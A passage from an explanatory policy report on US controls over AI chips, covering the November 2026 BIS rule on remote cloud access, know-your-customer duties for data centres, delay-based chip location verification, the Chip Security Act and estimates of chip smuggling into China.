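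In September 2024 BIS proposed a different kind of rule, which would have required companies to report on their own activities. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model or acquiring a computing cluster above set sizes. Companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm that, so that officials could distinguish them from companies that had failed to report. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* says that the rule would also have covered cloud providers that supply AI developers, and that the Commerce Department had already collected answers to a similar compulsory survey from the main companies. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, as Mayer Brown's *US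 Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains. BIS said it needed the information to check that models were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for adversaries to misuse.

Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. AGORA's copies, collected in November 2024 and March 2025, list both as unfinished. President Trump removed the basis for the September proposal when he revoked Order 14110. The revocation did not affect his own 2021 order, so BIS could still have finished the part about customers' identity.

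BIS meanwhile addressed cloud customers through its oversight of chip sales. In May 2025 it warned exporters to be suspicious if a cloud provider anywhere wanted advanced chips to train models for companies headquartered in China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made KYC a condition of some permitted chip sales to China, requiring the Chinese recipient to screen its users and keep out parties that US rules prohibit.

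### The rule of November 2026

BIS's interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency invites comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

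The central provision requires anyone who exports, re-exports or hands over an advanced AI chip to have a licence if they know that the chip will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

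With the rounded TPP of an H100, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The *National Law Review* commentary uses the more exact figure of 15,832 TPP per H100 and gets 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. For Nvidia's newer products, it calculates that 334 B200 chips or four GB300 racks of 72 chips each would cross the threshold. The threshold is fixed in TPP, so the number of chips it allows will fall as chips get faster.

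This is a small amount of computing power. By Scher and Thiergart's conversion, 750 H100s draw about 0.75 megawatts. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. A training run of 10²⁵ operations on 750 H100s would take about fifteen months at a third of the chips' peak speed, the rate used in the earlier example of 40,000 missing chips. The threshold is also less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that each customer could have received in a year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn.

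The threshold covers both single sites and "linked data centers", whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by renting out 500 H100s in each of two connected buildings. It is less clear whose rentals count towards the total. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that all covered companies receive at the site. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company and advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s, the operator would be over the threshold on WilmerHale's reading but possibly not on Katten's. On either reading, a company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators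 and stay below the threshold, and neither operator would know about the other.

#### Ownership checks and refusals

The chip seller has to do most of the checking. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether persons in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. BIS says it included indirect ownership so that companies could not avoid the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

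The ownership check is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the instruction on checks appears to cover control as well as ownership. Suppose a start-up has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, but a Chinese investor holds 30 per cent of the shares and appoints most of the board. The seller would have to find out about the investor and then decide whether the start-up counts as Chinese.

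If a data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives each company a commercial reason to produce the record. A data centre that protects its customers' privacy may be unable to buy chips. Filipinos had a similar reason to supply their names when Clavería banned documents without the new surnames.

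The rule also applies to indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, it covers a data centre that rents to a company outside the restricted countries if that company is training or providing AI models for a Chinese company. An operator must therefore ask what its customers do for their own customers. If there is a reseller, the chip seller asks the operator, the operator asks the reseller, and the reseller asks the user. If each answer were correct 90 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be correct about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

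Sellers and data centres keep the records on the world's cloud customers, and BIS can ask for them but doesn't receive a full list. In Scott's terms, BIS now depends more on local trackers, because Nvidia and the server makers have to find out about their customers' customers on its behalf. These trackers are liable if they get the answer wrong, unlike the French nobles who interpreted the pinte.

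#### Chips already in place

A check at the time of sale could not catch the operator in Johor, who rented to a bank first and to a Chinese company later. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs its own licence even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the licence requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator who took no part in the original purchase. A seller who ships without a licence must tell the buyer in writing that such a change would need permission.

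Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that do not may face future export restrictions. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. The threat is still serious, because an operator that lost access to American chips could not buy the same products to expand or replace its machines.

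BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. No licence is necessary if the rented chips are used for nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the computing power and the checks made. A system that also generates text, images or other new content does not qualify. But according to Katten, the rule's introduction seems to conflict with the exception, because it allows operators who serve recommender systems to continue without a licence for only 90 days.

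#### Monthly reports for five countries

BIS now requires a licence for any advanced AI chip that goes to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever its use, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. No licence is needed if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, but the supplier must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month.

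Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the contents of the reports: the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any other end users, the product name and stock number, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports come closer to a chip registry than anything else in the rule, but they do not include serial numbers. An official could use a year of reports to count the H100s that had reached an American company's sites in Malaysia, but could not match a chip found in China to any of the shipments or learn who was renting the chips.

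BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status for the country. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would give its government its own figures to answer such accusations.

### What a provider sees and what the rule uses

To run its business, a cloud provider needs to know the name on the contract, who pays, how many chips of which model the customer has, and for how many hours. It can also measure how much electricity the chips use and how much data enters and leaves.

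These facts are enough to set an upper limit on a customer's computation. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. At a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, the chips can perform at most

1,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The actual number of operations will be lower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The customer can count the operations exactly, but the provider normally can't.

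A cloud provider doesn't ordinarily see a customer's code, its data or the model it is building, because the customer runs its own software, often encrypts its data, and usually has a contract that limits what the provider may inspect. A company that sells access to a finished AI model sees much more, because its customers' requests pass through its software. KYC rules for rented chips mostly concern providers of the first kind.

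The November rule uses some of the facts that providers have, along with others that they can get only by asking:

| Fact | Can the provider normally see it? | Use in the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and headquarters | Yes, from the contract and company documents | Decides whether the customer is covered |
| Ultimate parent and owners | Only from documents or outside searches | Decides whether the customer is covered |
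| Number and model of chips | Yes | Counts towards the threshold, as TPP |
| Hours of use | Yes, for billing | Does not affect the threshold |
| Electricity use | Yes | None |
| Whom the customer is working for | Only if the customer says | Can bring other customers under the rule |
| Purpose of the work | Only if the customer says | Matters mainly for recommender systems |
| Code, data and model | Normally no | None |

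The result is a state simplification in Scott's sense. BIS reduces a rental to a country and a quantity, which officials can compare across every data centre in the world. Because TPP measures speed, the quantity doesn't reflect how long the rental lasts. A Chinese company that rented 760 H100s for one day would be over the threshold, while one that rented 700 for a year would be under it, although it could do more than 300 times as much computation.

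The provision also mostly ignores what customers use the chips for. If a Chinese hospital group rented 800 H100s abroad to analyse scans, the operator would need a licence. If a Dutch company rented 8,000 to build a model for cyberattacks, the operator would not need one under this provision, unless the Dutch company was working for a restricted one. This is defensible if the aim is to limit how much computing power China can use, since companies can quickly switch chips from one use to another. But the rule is poorly suited to finding dangerous projects in general, which was closer to the aim of the 2024 proposals.

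The recommender exception shows why BIS might prefer to ask where a company is headquartered rather than what it uses chips for. To rely on the exception, someone has to establish that the chips are used only to rank and recommend. But a chip that ranks videos looks the same from outside as one that trains a chatbot, so the provider will mostly have to take the customer's word.

The *National Law Review* commentary explains that the rule, as written, also leaves out a large group of rentals, those from American data centres, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. A Chinese company could still try to rent 1,000 H100s from a provider in Texas. The January 2024 proposal would have required such a provider to identify its foreign customers, and BIS has not replaced it with anything equivalent.

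### Can BIS regulate a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its power over exports. That power clearly covers shipping chips, but a customer who rents a chip receives only the results of a calculation. In guidance that cloud companies widely relied on, BIS previously said that providing computational capacity was not subject to the export regulations because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale, which quotes this passage, considers it unclear whether the Act gives BIS the authority for every part of the new rule.

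The Remote Access Security Act would expand the 2018 law to cover access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). WilmerHale reported that it had not become law as of 18 November, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS had supported the bill, so a company challenging the rule can ask why BIS sought a power it now claims it already had.

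BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. The rule still formally regulates chips, since a seller needs a licence to ship one because of what the buyer will do with it, and export law has long restricted goods by end use. This argument is strongest for new sales. It is weaker for chips already abroad, because BIS has to describe a new customer's login as a transfer of the hardware. It is weakest for the 90-day requirement on existing services, which may involve no new shipment. A court could strike down that requirement and leave the checks on new sales in place.

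BIS now says that the October 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China always covered a data centre in which a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Operators who relied on the old guidance now have to choose between reporting conduct they thought was lawful and risking a penalty if BIS is right.

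BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to have a rule at all.

### How well KYC has worked in banking

Slack and colleagues compared the 2024 cloud proposal to the know-your-customer (KYC) duties that banks have had for decades. A bank must identify its customers and the people who own its corporate customers, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Governments impose these duties mainly to stop money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from.

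Governments recover only a tiny share of criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), estimated that authorities seized well under 1 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 per cent. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, concluded that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the sums recovered.

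Both figures depend on estimates of how much criminal money exists, which nobody can measure directly. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday (2018) find in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* that the available data are too poor for a proper evaluation. Recovered money may also be the wrong measure, because the checks may deter some criminals from trying to open an account, and bank records help the police with other crimes. The US Government Accountability Office (2020) surveyed six federal law-enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72 per cent of their investigators had used banks' reports between 2015 and 2018. This is good evidence that investigators find the records useful, but it doesn't show how much crime the checks prevent.

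Banks also file far more reports than law enforcement follows up. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks and has an interest in lighter rules, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report but loses little by reporting too much. The November rule gives chip sellers a similar incentive to collect extensive records on every data centre, whether or not anyone reads them.

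For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks by posing as consultants and emailing more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards required these firms to identify their clients. Of those that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain did worse than firms in tax havens. Many countries have since tightened their rules. But a data centre that checks a customer's ultimate parent relies on the same kind of paperwork, so a buyer who can set up a company without revealing its owner can give the data centre documents that are genuine but misleading.

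Cloud providers have a large advantage over banks because very few customers rent 750 H100s at once, while banks must look for criminals among millions of ordinary customers. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 750 H100s would cost about $13 million a year, so the provider can afford to visit the customer's offices, trace its investors and ask why it needs the chips. Most customers who rent a handful of chips fall far below the threshold, and checking them thoroughly would add cost without giving officials much information.

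A single failure matters more for a cloud provider than for a bank. One missed launderer is a small part of a large flow of money, but a provider that misses one front company may have rented a Chinese developer enough chips to train a model, which the developer can keep after the lease ends.

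## How can the location of a chip be verified?

Registries and KYC rules depend on what companies report. If an operator in Johor tells a registry that it still has all 1,000 of its H100s, officials need an independent way to check whether the chips are there. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would require such a method for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

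### Inspection, attestation and signal

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the bill and in June 2026 filed a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lists three ways to verify a chip's location. Someone can inspect or count the chips at the approved site, a reliable company can regularly attest that it still has them all, or a trusted server can exchange a timed signal with each chip. The Secretary of Commerce may accept other methods that show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. The Secretary may also vary the method by region and company, so a little-known operator near China could face stricter checks than an American one in Norway.

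An inspector can read serial numbers, find unregistered chips, and check chips that are switched off or still in their boxes. Between visits, an operator can move chips unobserved. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The Commerce Department could address this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

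Inspections also need staff, and the bill provides few. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, so exporters or outside auditors would probably have to make most of the visits. Inspectors could avoid some travel by having the operator walk through the site with a video camera. But operators can stage or manipulate a video tour more easily than a physical visit, for example with AI-generated video, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

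Attestation is the easiest method for officials, because the company does the work. Under Huizenga's text, an attestation can come from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable. The American company must also certify that it continuously controls the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably certify this for a data centre that it runs in Malaysia, but not for machines that it had sold to a local firm.

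The attestation gives officials no evidence beyond the company's word, so its value depends on what the company would lose by lying. A large American cloud provider could lose its access to chips, but a shell company set up to buy one shipment has little to lose. Officials who accept an attestation are relying on a local tracker, in Scott's sense, and the bill is meant to limit them to trackers whom American courts can punish.

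The signal is the only method of the three that could check chips every day without anyone visiting.

| | Inspection | Attestation | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials learn | Which chips an inspector saw | What the holder swears to | The greatest possible distance between chip and server |
| How often | At each visit | At each reporting date | Whenever the chip is online |
| Covers chips in storage | Yes | Yes | No |
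| Main weakness | Chips can move between visits | The holder may lie or be mistaken | A slow reply has many possible causes |

### How a delay limits a distance

Brass and Aarne set out the signal method for AI chips in IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They first considered satellite positioning, because a GPS receiver can find its position to within a few metres. But GPS signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and researchers have built equipment to fake them for about $200. In 2013 a University of Texas team used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. An internet address also gives a clue to a machine's location, but users can easily disguise their address.

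Both methods rely on data that the holder can falsify with their own equipment. The signal method instead relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. It needs a server (which IAPS calls a landmark) at a known location and a chip that stores a secret key.

The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key, as in the identity check for a registry, and returns the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance or replay an old one. The signal had to go out and come back within the measured time, so

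distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. This area includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia, but no part of mainland China or Hainan. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 kilometres, and the chip could be in southern China, since Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A chip in the building next to the server could also take 30 milliseconds to reply if its connection were slow.

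The measured time includes the time the chip takes to sign. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometres to the chip's calculated maximum distance, which makes the test less precise but never makes the chip appear closer than it is.

A radio or satellite link can be faster than fibre, so officials can instead calculate the maximum distance from the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The 4-millisecond reply then puts the chip within 600 kilometres of Singapore, still far from China, and no network could make a more distant chip reply as quickly. However, more chips that are where their owners say they are will fail the test, because their replies must arrive sooner to rule out the same place.

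How soon depends on the distance between the server and the place that officials want to rule out. The longest acceptable reply time is twice that distance divided by the signal speed. IAPS gives the approximate distances for Seoul and Gdańsk:

| Server | Place to rule out | Distance | Longest reply at fibre speed | Longest reply at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, southern China | 1,900 km | 19 ms | 12.7 ms |
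| Seoul | Qingdao, eastern China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

In Gdańsk, the signing alone could use up the allowance. IAPS concludes that several servers would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are all far from the restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, one server might cover only a single large city or subregion.

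The method suits BIS's purpose better than Malaysia's. BIS mostly wants to know that a chip is not in China, and a single fast reply to a server in Singapore is enough to show that. Malaysia's trade ministry wants to know that imported chips are still in Malaysia, and a circle of 400 kilometres around Singapore also covers Singapore and part of Indonesia. Officials could use several servers to narrow the area to the overlap of their circles. IAPS cites recent work on locating machines on the internet that reached a median error below 10 kilometres with very good server coverage, but notes that most academic work does not deal with people trying to hide a machine.

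### Why a slow reply is weak evidence

A fast reply with a valid signature is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering about 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500.

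The distance limit calculated from a delay can be far greater than the true distance. IAPS quotes measurements in which a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds and one between Seoul and Bratislava about 349, although Bratislava is some nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, 356 milliseconds gives a limit of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the measurement does not rule out any location.

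IAPS experimented with real delays and found that honest chips would probably often fail the stricter vacuum limit, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". Suppose an exporter has sold 10,000 chips and smugglers have moved 100 of them to China. If half of the 9,900 chips still in place reply too slowly, officials will have 4,950 false alarms and 100 real ones, so only about 2 per cent of the slow chips will have moved. If better-placed servers cut the failure rate for honest chips to 5 per cent, there will be 495 false alarms, and about 17 per cent of the slow chips will have moved. That would help inspectors decide which chips to check, but a slow reply alone would hardly justify a penalty.

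Repeating the test helps, since congestion can only delay a reply. A server can query the same chip a thousand times and keep the fastest reply. Repetition does not correct for an indirect route, but officials can compare each chip's reply times with its earlier ones. If a chip has replied in 5 milliseconds for a year and then takes 40, it may have moved, or its data centre may have changed its internet connection.

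A chip that does not respond presents a similar problem, because it may be in a warehouse, under repair, or running in a data centre that blocks the signal. The second IAPS report therefore suggests using the signal as a first check, then sending an inspector or asking for a video tour if the replies look wrong.

### Tests and remaining weaknesses

The method has worked in small trials. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions an H100 demonstration. Because these chips are already on the market, the trials are good evidence that the signal needs no new hardware. The trials cannot show how many chips at their declared locations would wrongly fail the check across thousands of sites with different networks.

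Alphabet may have used a similar method on a larger scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters that the company tracks its own AI chips in all its data centres to protect them from theft. That would be easier than tracking smuggled chips, because smugglers have a reason to defeat the tracking.

A smuggler can slow the replies, which enlarges the circle until it includes both the true location and the declared one. A faster private line can make a chip appear closer than it is if the server assumes ordinary internet delays, although no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. An attacker could also break into one of the servers and falsify its measurements, a particular risk for servers inside a hostile country. To counter slowed replies, IAPS proposes that officials count a chip's location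 as unconfirmed whenever its reply takes longer than a fixed limit, whatever the reason. Smugglers who delay replies past the limit then gain only an unconfirmed result, which many legitimate chips with slow replies will also receive.

The most serious weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's key could answer in its place from an approved location. Scher and Thiergart raised the same concern about the H100's key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a key. Their first version re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but their tests were small, and a registry would need to tell millions of chips apart.

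IAPS sorts potential cheaters into three groups. Even a weak check would probably deter companies with a lot to lose. Shell companies and firms with ties to hostile governments would spend money on evasion but still want to stay hidden, so IAPS thinks the signal would probably deter them too, especially combined with a chip registry. Hostile states would not care about being discovered and could probably defeat the signal, though at some expense and with occasional mistakes. IAPS compares the method to a spam filter, which people keep using although some spam gets through.

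Ansari proposes a similar standard for chip controls in general. Officials should aim to make interference evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, rather than impossible. By that standard, a signal can be useful even if a capable state could fake it, as long as faking it leaves traces.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

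Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia took a different position in technical discussions. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had responded to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. Foster has an interest in the bill's passage, and nobody else has publicly confirmed the conversation. However, his account fits Nvidia's statement, quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that software for location verification is "technically feasible to develop". In 2025 Foster had already told Reuters that Nvidia's chips contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

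The two sides are partly answering different questions. Foster and the experts say that a chip can sign a challenge and a server can time the reply, and the H100 prototypes support them. The industry wants proof that the system would work everywhere at once, and trade associations said in a letter that it must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system on a global scale before deploying it. The industry is right that the rate of false alarms is uncertain, but officials could measure it by starting with one region or one model of chip, which Huizenga's text appears to allow.

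Cost is less open to dispute. In 2024 IAPS expected a software system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million exported chips, that would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year, or about one to six hours' rent at the illustrative price of $2 an hour.

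The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared the options in September 2026 and found that the signal method was also the cheapest. Infobae, an Argentine news site, repeats this finding from MIT Technology Review but doesn't give CSET's figures. The finding is plausible because the same servers can check any number of chips, while the cost of inspection rises with the number of sites. MIT Technology Review also considers the signal method the hardest of the three to evade, though that probably depends on how often inspectors would come and whether they would give notice.

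The disagreement over timing depends on whether Nvidia would have to redesign its chips. Transformer reports that some have called the proposed timetable unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks and helps to fund Transformer's publisher, replies that Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS estimates that the software could be ready in as little as six months. The objection is weaker against Huizenga's June text, which says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware for location verification.

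#### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips are performing in different data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install location-verification software. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, the software will let Nvidia confirm the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. Nvidia will also check in person, after delivery, that equipment is where it should be. The company has not disclosed what will happen to customers that refuse.

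Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is the largest figure available for any such system outside a chip owner's own sites, but a small part of the market. Even if all 100,000 were GB300 chips, each equal to about 2.6 H100s, they would equal 260,000 H100s, or about 1.3 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates the industry had sold by the end of 2025. The announcement also applies only to neoclouds, which excludes general cloud providers, universities and distributors with chips in warehouses.

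The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, since a company is unlikely to impose an unworkable tool on its own customers. But a tool that customers install to manage their machines may not be secure against customers who try to deceive it. Nvidia would also be checking buyers it depends on for revenue, which gives officials a reason to want the results directly. The company played down the problem as recently as October, when it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Epoch AI's median estimate was that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled.

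### The Chip Security Act's progress and current text

Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes a bill that eight House members from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025. It would have required companies such as Nvidia to include location technology in their chips before exporting them. By July its drafters had softened the bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version, extends the deadline from 180 days after enactment to one year. It also requires each chip to be "secured by" a security mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, and adds inspections and company certifications to the list of acceptable mechanisms.

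The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. FastDemocracy's page on the bill, *Chip Security Act*, lists the vote as 42 to 0. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says the bill took account of technical help from the Trump administration and comments from industry.

Support for the bill grew in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute this to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned for 11 days after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the company at the centre of Malaysia's smuggling allegations. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the bill into the final defence package. Eastland reported this for Bloomberg a day later, citing unnamed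 people who said the bill had changed little. Congress had not yet passed the package, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

If the final wording stays close to Huizenga's June text, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to report to Congress on which methods it plans to use, 270 days to propose regulations, and one year to finalize them and begin to require a security mechanism. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the requirement would take effect by the end of 2027. The annual reviews that follow could lead to stronger mechanisms.

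Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, summarised its aim by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The June text is looser, and would let the Secretary accept an attestation from an American cloud company without any signal. The committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June text requires it only as far as is consistent with the department's recommendations to Congress. The Secretary could also waive any requirement that unduly burdened American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A rule that companies must tell BIS when a check fails is optional, and companies would first have reasonable time to repair the mechanism.

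The text also does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop it from working outside an approved area. Officials would learn that a chip had probably gone to China but could not turn it off. Foster hopes to remove this limit next year with a separate bill on operating licences. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

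BIS has previously made proof of chips' location a condition of trade. Under its 2025 rules, a foreign data-centre company that wanted one kind of advance authorisation to receive chips had to be able to show that the chips had not left the country. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, notes that BIS named delay measurement as a possible way to do so. The November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre authorisation, as Holland & Knight points out. Huizenga's text would let the department restore some of the incentive by recommending looser export controls for countries whose chips have security mechanisms.

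A further provision would allow, but not require, the Secretary to keep a registry of chips exported from the United States, recording the location and current end user of each. The Secretary could require this information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips. CBO expects companies to have it readily available, which is plausible for chipmakers and distributors but less so for the owner of a building in Johor where tenants install their own machines.

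## How do the records come to be wrong?

Inspectors, cloud companies and timing servers check chips against records that somebody wrote. Some records are out of date, and others are false because the chip's holder wants them to be. Smuggling into China is the best-documented source of false records, although nobody knows how many chips it involves.

### How many chips have reached China against the rules

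Researchers can't count smuggled chips, so they extrapolate from known cases. An early estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, a real cloud company buys far more and forwards part of the order. They ran the simulation many times, drawing plausible values for the number of firms and the size of orders, and reported the spread of results.

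As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total, but the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to reach its median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. For the first, Epoch AI listed every publicly alleged case from 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 chips with the computing power of some 282,000 H100s. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the total had come to light. Epoch AI based that share partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80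 per cent plausible.

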